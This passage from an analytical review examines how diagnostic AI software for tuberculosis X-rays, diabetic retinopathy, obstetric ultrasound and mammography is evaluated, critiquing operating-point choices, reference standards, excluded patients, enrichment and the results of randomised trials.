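WHO's 2021 recommendation extended to any product that performed no worse than the original three in an external test. It did not recommend particular brands, so health services had to choose which to buy themselves, as AuntMinnie's *AI could help diagnose TB in developing countries* pointed out. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for a central assessment by FIND, a non-profit organisation in Geneva that evaluates diagnostic tests. Six products met WHO's performance standards for people aged 15 and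 over, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO's full report, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), covers community screening and health facilities separately.

*FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024) describes FIND's archive of almost 20,000 chest X-rays from five WHO regions. Developers never receive the images, so FIND can reuse them to test new software versions. This is a clear improvement on one-off studies in which companies score the images themselves, but the archive still has the problems that all archives share, the most important of which is how testers choose the operating point.

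### An operating point chosen afterwards

In most of these comparisons, the investigators chose the score threshold after seeing the scores and the laboratory results. This is a reasonable way to compare products because it holds sensitivity constant. But a clinic has to choose its threshold before it knows who is ill. A specificity of 70% at 90% sensitivity is useful only if the clinic can find the threshold that gives 90% sensitivity among its own patients.

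That score varies widely, even for one version of one product. The table shows results for version 7 of CAD4TB, which scores images from 0 to 100.

| Evaluation | People tested | Operating point | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codlin and colleagues | Mobile screening, Viet Nam | 46.7 | 95.5% | 45.3% |
| Qin and colleagues | National survey, South Africa | 3 | 89.9% | 55.7% |
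| Scott and colleagues | Community screening, South Africa | 5 | 90.4% | 44.9% |
| Worodria and colleagues | Clinic patients with a cough, seven countries | about 36 | 90% | 73.5% |

In an earlier evaluation in Dhaka, with X-rays from about 24,000 people, an operating point of 50 gave 90% sensitivity. Qin and colleagues calculated that the same setting would have found only 64% of the cases in the South African survey, so a programme that copied it from the Dhaka study would have missed 36 of every 100 people with tuberculosis instead of the expected 10. Similarly, settings that gave qXR and InferRead more than 95% sensitivity in Viet Nam would have given them 83% and 76% in South Africa.

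The threshold of 50 set by CAD4TB's developer was no safer. Scott and colleagues found that it gave a sensitivity of 62.1% and a specificity of 89.7%. They modelled the screening of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. With a threshold of 5, the screening programme carries out 5,545 laboratory tests and finds 59 cases, while with a threshold of 50 it carries out 1,082 tests and finds 40. Giving everyone the laboratory test, with no X-ray reading, finds 65 cases, because the laboratory test also misses some.

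Community screening finds disease at an earlier stage, which probably explains part of the difference in scores. But the best threshold also varies between countries among patients with symptoms. In the preliminary seven-country analysis, a single threshold gave CAD4TB 90% sensitivity overall but only 80% in Tanzania. Lowering it enough to reach 90% in Tanzania would have reduced specificity there to 48%.

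Chance adds further uncertainty. An operating point that finds 90% of 258 cases may find a different share of the next 258. In the South African survey, the 95% confidence interval for Lunit's sensitivity ran from 85.6% to 93.3%. A more realistic test would choose the operating point on one group of patients and measure both sensitivity and specificity on another.

In its guideline, WHO tells programmes to calibrate the software for each setting and population, and some countries have run tests on local images. *Validation of several TB-CAD chest-X-ray applications in individuals with presumptive TB* evaluated qXR and six other products in Delhi to choose a product and a score before deployment. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand (2025) tested CAD4TB on 1,012 X-rays from a Thai dataset. Its report describes CAD4TB as an adjunct to clinical assessment, a more limited role than WHO's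 recommendation allows. Local calibration requires laboratory results from enough local patients, and these are hardest to get in places with the fewest experts.

### What counts as the truth

All these accuracy figures also depend on the reference standard. The simplest is the opinion of experts who look at the same images. In *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) did part of their evaluation of JF CXR-1, a Chinese product, on X-rays that a panel of experts had annotated.

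Suppose that 100 people in an archive have a disease, and that experts recognise 80 of them from the images. The software flags 85, made up of 75 of the experts' 80 and 10 whom they missed. Neither the experts nor the software flags anyone healthy. The software is more accurate, with a true sensitivity of 85% against the experts' 80%. If the test treats the experts' opinion as the truth, the software's measured sensitivity is 75 out of 80, or 94%. The 10 extra cases count as false alarms, and the 10 people whom both missed count as correctly cleared. The software's measured sensitivity is therefore too high, yet it still appears worse than the experts, who score 100% by definition.

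Experts and software probably make many of the same errors, because both work from the same image and developers often train software on experts' labels. A test that treats experts' readings as the truth can show that software imitates experts well, but it can't show that software is better than they are or reveal disease that neither can see.

**Laboratory confirmation** avoids this problem because finding bacteria in sputum does not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, but laboratory tests also make errors. Of the 501 people with tuberculosis in Scott and colleagues' study, 247 tested positive on both a DNA test and a culture, 158 on the DNA test alone and 96 on the culture alone. An evaluation that used only the DNA test would have counted those 96 people as healthy and recorded a false alarm whenever the software flagged one of them. The DNA test can also stay positive for months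 after successful treatment, so some of the 158 may not have been ill.

Codlin and colleagues relied mainly on a single sputum sample from each person. They note that in some screening programmes the Xpert test has found as few as 57% of the cases that culture found. Missed cases make software look less specific than it is, because correctly flagging one counts as a false alarm. They affect the comparison with doctors less, because the doctors' correct flags are miscounted in the same way.

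Follow-up can identify some of the cases that laboratory tests miss. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis, for a median of 4.6 years. Routine sputum testing at the start found 7 cases, and more thorough testing found 16 others. Another 38 people developed tuberculosis later. Among people with high software scores and a negative routine test, more than 30% were found to have tuberculosis on further testing or during follow-up. Many apparent false alarms were therefore early warnings or cases that the routine test had missed. But a person who falls ill three years after an X-ray may have been healthy when it was taken, so long follow-up can also lead evaluators to count a correct negative result as a miss.

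**A reading centre** usually provides the reference standard for retinal software, since no laboratory test can confirm diabetic retinopathy. Its graders are less likely to miss the same disease as the software only if they have better images, as they did in the IDx-DR trial. In the study of the handheld version, experts who read the same photographs as the software missed the same 14 eyes. If their readings had been the reference standard, the study would have counted those 14 misses as correct results. Even graders with better photographs can miss disease, so a reading centre protects less against shared errors than a laboratory test does.

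### Who gets the reference test

A good reference standard is of limited use if investigators apply it only to some people. The South African survey screened 35,191 people but requested sputum only from the 9,066 who reported symptoms or whose X-ray looked abnormal to a survey physician. Nobody knows how many of the others had tuberculosis, and Qin and colleagues had to leave them out.

This also affects the survey physicians' measured accuracy. They had marked 240 of the 258 confirmed cases as suggestive of tuberculosis, an apparent sensitivity of 93%. The other 18, whose X-rays they had called normal, all had symptoms, because the survey did not test anyone with a normal X-ray and no symptoms. The calculation therefore leaves out any cases the physicians missed in that group.

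The effect on software's measured accuracy can be large. Suppose a survey of 35,000 people tests 9,000 of them and finds 260 cases. Among the people tested, the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. If the other 26,000 include 80 undetected cases, of which the software would flag 8, and it would clear 95% of the healthy people in this group, its sensitivity in the whole population is 71% and its specificity is 86%. Testing the software only on the archive would therefore overstate its sensitivity and understate its specificity.

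Researchers disagree about the second effect. Qin and colleagues expected their estimates of sensitivity and specificity to be too high. Scott and colleagues cite a study suggesting that leaving out people with normal X-rays or no symptoms makes specificity look much too low. The second view is more convincing, because most of the people left out are healthy and have clear lungs, and images of clear lungs are the easiest to classify. The low specificities in these archives therefore exaggerate the number of needless laboratory tests in a real screening programme. The sensitivities, which matter more for safety, are probably too high.

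Some investigators instead count untested people as healthy, which causes a different error. WHO's 2021 guideline contains a second set of figures for human readers, from a review of 22 screening studies, in which looking for any abnormality on the X-ray had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89%. Human readers in the software evaluations had a specificity of only 14–63%. The populations differed, but so did the treatment of untested people. According to WHO's annex to the guideline, only 2 of the 22 studies had a low risk of bias in their reference standard. The annex says a common fault in the same review's studies of symptoms was to class people as free of tuberculosis because they had a clear X-ray and no symptoms. If an X-ray reading helps to define who is healthy, readings of that X-ray will appear accurate. Studies of prolonged cough with a sounder reference standard found a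 sensitivity of 29%, compared with 42% across all studies.

### What the archive leaves out

Investigators often remove the images that cause the most trouble in practice. Codlin and colleagues excluded 31 X-rays that either doctor considered poor, as well as images in which jewellery, a pacemaker or another object hid part of the lungs. The preliminary seven-country analysis left out everyone for whom any product failed to return a valid result. CAD4TB had failed on 91 people and DrAid, a Vietnamese product, on 111, or 2–3% of those enrolled. A clinic still has to deal with these patients, by repeating the X-ray, sending them for a laboratory test or letting them go home without an answer.

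The X-ray system may also affect accuracy. Codlin and colleagues kept only images from the two systems that had taken 99% of the pictures, and some products' accuracy still differed between them. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis receives a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For Oxipit's software, the figure was 0.77 on one system and 0.65 on the other, although the company had described it as suitable for any system. Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap, since tuberculosis was much more common among those X-rayed on the second system.

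A test on stored images also can't show whether the nurse or technician who will operate the software can take a usable picture, connect the equipment, respond to an error message or make sure that a flagged patient provides sputum.

New versions can make a result obsolete within months. WHO's panel reviewed version 6 of CAD4TB and version 2 of qXR, but the comparison in Viet Nam, published later the same year, used versions 7 and 3. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, note that software needs constant evaluation because developers update it much more often than traditional diagnostic tests. Manufacturers usually present an update as an improvement, but nobody had independently compared versions of Lunit's product before Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) did so in *Comparison of different Lunit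 INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. Even a real improvement can cause harm if it changes the scale of the scores and a clinic keeps its old operating point.

Finally, an archive may contain few patients like those a programme serves. Only 2 of the 1,032 people in the Vietnamese archive were known to have HIV, and 72% were 55 or older. None of the comparisons described here included children under 15. HIV can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. In Scott and colleagues' study, CAD4TB's area under the curve was 0.76 for people with HIV and 0.85 for those without. Qin and colleagues also found lower figures for people with HIV, but the differences could have been due to chance.

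The problem was clearer for people who had already had tuberculosis, whose lungs may still be scarred. With qXR set to the middle of its scale, specificity in the South African survey was 87% for people with no history of the disease and 37% for people with a history of it. A programme could use a separate operating point for each group if it knows which group each person belongs to. In the seven-country study, doing so improved accuracy in most groups, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people with a history of tuberculosis. Better calibration is therefore unlikely to be enough for these patients, and a programme that serves many of them may have to send more people straight to a laboratory test.

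## Trials in clinics run by non-specialists

IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% in primary care offices, down from 97% for an almost identical version in a laboratory test on stored photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest three reasons for the drop. Office staff took the photographs, which were worse than a professional's. The graders who set the reference standard used images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's, so they could find disease that the software's images didn't show. The trial also enrolled patients before anyone knew who had the disease, which avoids some of the selection that goes into an archive. From the laboratory result alone, a regulator would have expected the software to miss 3 in 100 cases of disease instead of 13.

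### The IDx-DR trial step by step

Between January and July 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. Each practice chose one or more of its own employees to operate the camera. These employees had to attest that they had never photographed an eye. They received four hours of training before the trial and no more during it.

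Each visit followed the same sequence:

1. The employee took two photographs of each eye and sent them to the software, which checked their quality within seconds.
2. If the software rejected the photographs, the employee tried again, up to a limit of three attempts.
3. If the third attempt also failed, the patient received eye drops that widen the pupil, and the employee had three more attempts.
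4. The software returned one of three results: more than mild retinopathy, no such finding, or insufficient quality.
5. A certified photographer took the wider pictures for the reference standard and scanned the thickness of the retina. A reading centre graded these images without seeing the software's result.

About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops. In a separate check, 24 people went through the process ten times each, with three operators and two cameras. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, 23 of them got the same result every time the system produced one, and the other had one result that differed. The choice of operator therefore seems to have mattered little, at least among newly trained staff who knew investigators would check their work.

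The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived, held the results, and did all the maintenance. These steps made it hard for IDx to alter the results, but they could not prevent design choices that favoured the company, such as who could take part and what would count as success.

### What counted as success

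IDx discussed its targets with the FDA before the trial. Sensitivity had to exceed 85% and specificity 82.5%. The system met both targets, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

The trial measured sensitivity on 198 people with the disease, so the result is only an estimate of the software's sensitivity for everyone with the disease. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. Among 1,000 people with the disease, the software might miss as few as 88 or as many as 182. Because the interval includes values below 85%, the trial did not show that sensitivity exceeds 85%. The interval for specificity starts at 88.3%, so the trial did show that specificity exceeds 82.5%.

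The trial still succeeded under its own rules because its formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The planners had assumed the higher figures of 85% and 82.5% when they calculated how many people to enrol. With an observed sensitivity of 87.2%, proving a true value above 85% would take about 900 people with the disease, as many as the trial enrolled in total.

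People with the disease are hard to find in ordinary practices, so the protocol allowed enrichment, the deliberate recruitment of patients at higher risk. Partway through the trial, a statistician who could not see the software's results told the practices to look for people with poorly controlled blood sugar. This brought in 319 of the 819 people in the main analysis. Of those 319, 101 (32%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 97 (19%) of the other 500. With only those 97 cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity would have been about 13 points wide instead of 9.

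Enrichment can also make software look better than it is, because people with poorly controlled diabetes may have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. The investigators corrected specificity for enrichment but had decided in advance not to correct sensitivity, because they wanted more severe cases in the trial. They found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity, although 198 cases are too few to rule out a modest one.

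The origin of the targets is unclear. According to the 2018 report, they reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. The number of patients a company can recruit is a poor basis for deciding how much disease a test may miss. In their later report on the handheld version, Abràmoff and colleagues give the FDA's thresholds as 80% for both measures. They trace these to a Delphi process led by the agency, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until their views converge. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a trial of another product, describes 85% and 82.5% as FDA-mandated cut-offs and bases its sample size on them.

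The FDA has cleared retinal software with other targets, and its rule for such products sets no minimum for either measure. None of these accounts explains how the targets relate to the care patients would otherwise have had.

### Patients without a readable image

The IDx-DR trial's main figures leave out the 33 people for whom the software gave no result, 10 of whom had the disease. An analyst can also count them as missed or, since the practice should refer them, as flagged. The choice changes sensitivity:

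| Trial and disease | Ungradable left out | Counted as missed | Counted as flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, more than mild retinopathy (people) | 173/198 = 87.4% | 173/208 = 83.2% | 183/208 = 88.0% |
| EyeArt, more than mild retinopathy (eyes) | 92/99 = 92.9% | 92/104 = 88.5% | 97/104 = 93.3% |
| EyeArt, sight-threatening retinopathy (eyes) | 22/24 = 91.7% | 22/28 = 78.6% | 26/28 = 92.9% |

EyeArt is a competing product made by the Californian company Eyenuk. Its rows come from the FDA summary in Innolitics' *EyeArt* and cover the larger of two groups of primary care patients in its trial.

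Counting ungradable patients as flagged also adds false alarms. For IDx-DR, it lowers specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%, because 23 of the 33 ungradable patients did not have the disease.

Refusing to read a poor image is a safety mechanism only if somebody then examines the patient. Suppose that everyone whom IDx-DR flags sees an eye doctor, but only a share *r* of those without a result do. The share of diseased people who reach a doctor is then

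(173 + 10*r*) ÷ 208.

This is 88.0% if all of them go, 85.6% if half go and 83.2% if none do. In a town with an eye clinic, a refusal means the patient has to make a trip. Where the nearest eye doctor is a day's travel away, or there isn't one, a refusal may have the same effect as a missed case, except that the patient knows the test failed.

Patients whose images the software cannot grade are often the ones who most need an examination. In the EyeArt group, the software could not grade 14% of eyes with sight-threatening disease (4 of 28), compared with 3% of eyes without it (17 of 617). The FDA warns in its summary for IDx-DR that a patient who gets no result even after dilating drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract.

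In the IDx-DR trial, the investigators could not analyse 73 people because the software gave no result or the reading centre's grading was incomplete. Of these 73, 48% had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the unanalysed group and 28% of the analysed group. The report describes the two groups as not significantly different by race, but a simple test comparing these two shares shows a clear difference.

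Sensitivity also means little unless the trial reports what share of images the software could grade, because software that refuses every difficult image will look more accurate on the rest. That share can be much lower outside a trial. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* mentions a Thai field study in which the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images.

### Later trials of retinal software

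The later trials of EyeArt, LumineticsGo and AEYE-DS follow much the same design. LumineticsGo is the handheld version of IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. AEYE-DS comes from the New York company AEYE Health. In all of the trials, professional photographers took wide, stereoscopic pictures through dilated pupils, and a reading centre graded the pictures. All except EyeArt's also used scans of retinal thickness. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, or only the lower limit for LumineticsGo.

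| Trial | Camera, photographs per eye | People | Needed drops | Gradable | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Desktop, 2 | 819 | 24% | 96.1% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |
| EyeArt (per eye) | Desktop, 2 | 893 | Not used | 87.4% | 95.5% (92.4–98.5) | 85.0% (82.6–87.4) |
| LumineticsGo | Handheld, 1 | 567 | 16% of eyes | 95.8% | 81.5% (from 76.9) | 82.2% (from 78.4) |
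| AEYE-1 | Desktop, 1 | 462 | 12% | 99.1% | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld, 1 | 317, all from AEYE-1 | 10% | 99.3% | 92% (79–97) | 94% (90–96) |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld, 1 | 362 | 10% | 99% | 93% (80–97) | 89% (85–92) |

**EyeArt** has the most precise estimate of sensitivity. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (Ipp, Liljenquist and colleagues, 2021) reports its main results without drops. With drops for the eyes that needed them, the share of eyes that could be graded rose from 87.4% to 97.4%. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision threatening diabetic retinopathy* reports that Eyenuk, the company behind EyeArt, had aimed for a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 82.5%. Both confidence intervals lie entirely above those targets. The US National Institutes of Health supported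 the trial, but Eyenuk sponsored it and Eyenuk's chief executive co-wrote the paper.

The trial provides less evidence about primary care than its size suggests, because it also recruited at eye clinics. For the FDA's review, Eyenuk excluded, among others, 122 people who had enrolled at retina specialists' practices and 96 who already had a record of retinopathy. That left 655 people, of whom 380 came from primary care. Only 45 of those 380 joined while the practices were still enrolling patients consecutively, without favoring those more likely to have the disease. EyeArt detected all 11 diseased eyes in this group, a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval whose lower bound is 74%.

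EyeArt's figures are also per eye, while those for IDx-DR are per person. Counting people tends to raise sensitivity, because the software has two chances to detect disease in someone who has it in both eyes. It also tends to lower specificity, because the software has two chances to raise a false alarm in someone with two healthy eyes. LumineticsGo's sensitivity was 79.6% per eye and 81.5% per person, and its specificity was 88.4% per eye and 82.2% per person.

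**LumineticsGo** had the weakest results. Its operators, like those in the IDx-DR trial, had never photographed an eye, but they had two hours of training instead of four. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% per eye, and its main analysis found 79.6%, with a lower limit of 75.1%. The report's worst-case analysis, which counts ungradable eyes as errors, gives 64.5%, or 220 of 341 diseased eyes. Ungradable eyes can't explain the whole drop, because only 30 of the 341 were ungradable. If the software flagged 220 of the other 311, its unadjusted sensitivity was about 71%, which is below the 75% threshold. The main analysis resampled the data to make severe disease as common as in the target population, which may account for some of the gap between 71% and 79.6%.

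In the same trial, the software's measured sensitivity depended heavily on the reference standard. Sensitivity per eye rose from 79.6% to 97.3% when the investigators used the reading centre's grading of the handheld photographs as the truth, which excluded disease outside the photographs. A product with 97% sensitivity against this weaker standard may be no better than one with 80% against the stronger one.

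*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports high accuracy for **AEYE-DS** from one photograph per eye. People with no experience of retinal imaging operated the cameras in all three of its studies. The paper gives a total of more than 1,200 patients, but the second study reused 317 people from the first, so there were about 900 different people. AEYE Health employees co-wrote the paper, and the 510k Database lists the company as the third study's sponsor.

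The first study had stricter rules than the IDx-DR trial because the lower limit of each confidence interval had to exceed the target. The targets were 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and the lower limits were 83.3% and 88.2%. The study did not use enrichment, and only 57 of the people analyzed had the disease. AEYE-DS detected 53 of them. If it had detected 52, the lower limit for sensitivity would have fallen to about 81% and the study would have failed.

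By this rule, the handheld camera would have fallen short. The lower limit for sensitivity was 79% in the second study and 80% in the third, where the lower limit for specificity was 85%. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues write that all three studies exceeded their goals, but for the handheld camera only the point estimates consistently did. The FDA cleared the software for both cameras.

The desktop version had also been cleared despite missing a target. In a secondary analysis with two photographs per eye, the lower limit for specificity was 85.2%, below the goal of 87%. The company argued that the extra referrals carried no risk, and its instructions allow either number of photographs, according to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*.

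The trials do not establish Dvey-Aharon and colleagues' claim that their software is more sensitive than IDx-DR on the same desktop camera, at 93% against 86–87%. The confidence intervals overlap widely, the patients were different, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance with only 57 cases in one of the trials. A fair comparison would test both products on the same patients.

The case for AEYE-DS is stronger on convenience, since fewer patients needed dilating drops and fewer left without a result. Another argument for it is that only eye care providers can give the drops, which would defeat the purpose of testing in primary care. But patients in the IDx-DR trial received them in ordinary primary care offices, so who can give them seems to depend on local rules and willingness. The drops can still add up to half an hour to a visit.

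Data from a trial can continue to support a product after its software changes. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that the developer of IDx-DR tested version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in 2022, on data from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%. This is a sensible way to check that an update has not made the software worse, but it involves no new staff or patients, and it will become less informative if developers keep adjusting their software to the same images.

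### Replacing the skill of taking the image

A retinal camera is fairly easy to use after a few hours of training. Ultrasound is harder, because the operator has to move a probe until the right part of the body comes into view, then hold it there and measure. To estimate the age of a pregnancy, a sonographer measures the fetus's head, abdomen and thigh bone. Software can replace both the search and the measurements. A novice moves the probe across the mother's abdomen along set lines without looking for anything, which is called a blind sweep, and the software estimates the age of the pregnancy from the recording.

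In *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age From Blind Ultrasound Sweeps*, Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024) tested this with 400 women in Zambia and North Carolina. Sonographers first dated each pregnancy with an early scan, which served as the reference standard. Later, novices did blind sweeps with a cheap battery-powered device, and sonographers took the usual measurements with a high-quality machine. Between 14 and 27 weeks of pregnancy, the software's estimates from the sweeps were off by 3.2 days on average and the sonographers' estimates by 3.0 days. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.1 to 0.5 days, well within the 2-day margin the investigators had set for equivalence.

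This design shows how the novice and the software compare with an expert who examined the same patients, which the main retinal results do not show. However, the study enrolled only women with a single, living fetus and no known abnormality. A nurse in a clinic without ultrasound can't know in advance which women meet those conditions. A sonographer would normally notice twins or a dead fetus while taking the measurements, but software that only estimates gestational age may not detect them.

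Other systems help the novice take the image but leave the reading to an expert. In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use* (2021), Narang, Bae and colleagues had eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scan the hearts of 240 patients while software told them how to move the probe. Cardiologists judged the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle in 98.8% of patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%. Such a system could help a clinic only if it can send the images to a cardiologist.

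### From an accurate result to a benefit for patients

The retinal trials show that ordinary staff, after a few hours of training, can take photographs from which software gives a fairly accurate result for most patients. But the trials are too small to show how reliably the software detects rare, severe disease. IDx-DR flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 79%. To show that the software misses fewer than 1% of such patients, a trial would need to include about 300 of them, and the software would have to flag them all. If this form were as common as in the IDx-DR trial, researchers would have to analyse more than 15,000 people to find that many. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that AEYE-DS found every participant above a certain severity, "ensuring safety", but small trials can't support such a strong conclusion.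 The IDx-DR trial was also too small to measure how often the software leaves other eye diseases unnoticed.

The main results also don't compare the software with ordinary care, because they measure it against a reading centre that ordinary patients don't visit. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* partly fills this gap by comparing EyeArt with ophthalmologists' examinations of patients' dilated eyes. *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care*, a review, reports that among 521 patients, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%, while the ophthalmologists had a sensitivity of 27% and a specificity of 99%. The net benefit of each can be estimated for a clinic where 15% of patients have the disease, assuming that a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as finding a case does good. If the reported figures are typical, the net benefit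 is 134 per 1,000 patients for the software and 40 for the ophthalmologists, so the software would be better even if everyone attended an eye examination.

The ophthalmologists may not have performed as poorly as this suggests. Abràmoff and colleagues point out in their handheld study that the mildest disease counted as a case in these trials is "moderate" on one standard scale and "mild" on another. An ophthalmologist who saw a few small haemorrhages and recorded mild disease would therefore have missed a case by the trial's definition, perhaps with little harm to the patient. But according to the review, some ophthalmologists also missed sight-threatening disease, while EyeArt missed none.

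Finally, the IDx-DR trial did not measure whether the software's results helped patients. The software sent each disease result directly to the research firm running the trial. The practices' staff did not see it, so the trial did not test whether they would explain a result correctly and arrange a referral, or whether the patient would go. The software flagged 238 people, but the trial's results do not show how many of them later saw an eye doctor because of it, or kept sight they would otherwise have lost.

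## Randomised trials of replacing a reader

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the software or to the care they would otherwise have had. The groups are alike on average, so a large difference in their outcomes is probably due to the software. Accuracy studies compare software with a reference standard, but a randomised trial compares it with the existing service, including the patients who never turn up for an appointment. The result holds only for that comparator, so a trial in a city where 20% of patients see an eye doctor is a poor guide to the software's effect in a city where 90% do.

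### Eye examinations during a clinic visit

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two sites of a diabetes centre in Baltimore. None had had an eye examination in the previous six months. In one group, IDx-DR tested participants during their visit, and those it flagged received the result immediately, along with advice on seeing an eye doctor. The other group received a referral, with a scripted explanation and a handout on how to arrange the examination, which is more help than patients usually get.

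| Within six months | Software at the visit | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an eye examination of either kind | 81 of 81 (100%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |
| Follow-through, as the trial defined it | 16 of 25 flagged (64%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |
| Saw an eye care provider, as a share of the whole group | 16 of 81 (20%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |

The 100% is unsurprising, because the participants were already in the clinic and had agreed to take part. The 22% is more informative, because the investigators had expected about 60%, and most families did not make a second trip even with extra encouragement. However, attendance among all young people with diabetes is probably higher than 22%, because the trial excluded anyone with a recent examination and some of the control group may have been examined after the six months ended.

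The follow-through figures compare people who had just learned that they might have eye disease with people whom the clinic had advised to have a routine check. About the same share of each group saw an eye care provider (last row). The software mainly changed which patients went. A retina specialist reviewed all the software's images, and the resulting accuracy figures imply that 10 of the 25 flagged participants had the disease. If flagged participants with and without the disease were equally likely to go, about six with the disease saw an eye care provider. None of the 18 control participants who went had it. These numbers are very small, and the specialist may have missed the same disease as the software because both judged the same photographs.

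Part of the effect may come from the speed of the result. Wolf and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial, RAIDERS, in which assistive software gave patients their results on the spot. Follow-through was 30% higher than with remote reading, which took three to five days. The ACCESS investigators considered remote reading as their comparator but chose referral because it is the standard of care. ACCESS therefore can't show whether an autonomous reader does better than a person remotely reading images taken in the clinic.

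### A specialist clinic with too many patients

A charitable eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, has far more patients than its specialists can see. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial there that randomised 105 clinic days instead of individual patients. Eligible patients with diabetes had the IDx-DR test every day. On the 54 control days, they all then saw a specialist, whatever the result. On the other 51 days, patients whom the software cleared went home without seeing one. Neither the three specialists nor the patients knew which kind of day it was.

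The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist per hour on software days and 1.14 on control days, an increase of 40%. The specialists saw these patients at the same rate of 1.12 an hour on both kinds of day (858 in 763 hours on software days and 920 in 819 hours on control days). The whole gain came from the 331 patients whom the software cleared, each of whom counted as a completed visit. The gain is real if the software was right about them, but judging by its accuracy against a human grader (94% sensitivity and 84% specificity), it probably missed the disease in about six of them. The hospital advised cleared patients to return for a general eye examination after three months instead of the usual 12.

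The paper also reports that specialists' productivity rose by a factor of 2.65 after adjusting for their patients' more severe disease. This figure is unreliable because it assumes that all 858 patients with diabetes whom the specialists saw on those days had the same average severity as the 163 participants whom the software sent on. A more useful measure is the number of treatments scheduled for diabetic eye disease, which was 0.61 a day with the software and 0.70 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

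Neither trial was independent of the manufacturer, since both papers list Digital Diagnostics among the authors' affiliations. The Bangladeshi trial also had authors from Orbis International, an eye-care charity.

Neither trial measured vision, and detecting an effect on it would be very hard. In Channa and colleagues' model, switching from ordinary examinations to software saved the sight of only 90 in 100,000 patients over five years. A trial would need about 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Investigators therefore measure attendance or completed visits and rely on other evidence that early treatment saves sight.

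### Breast screening, where experts are available

Breast screening trials can compare software directly with expert readers, and they can also measure an outcome closer to health, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening examination found nothing and before the next one is due. Some grew quickly after the examination, but readers missed others. If software wrongly clears a mammogram that nobody else reads, doctors may later diagnose the cancer as an interval cancer.

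The Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored the mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the risk, and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

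| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that software would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. A press release carried by ecancer described this as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

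The improvement in sensitivity is less decisive than it looks. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Following the women for longer would help to distinguish these two groups.

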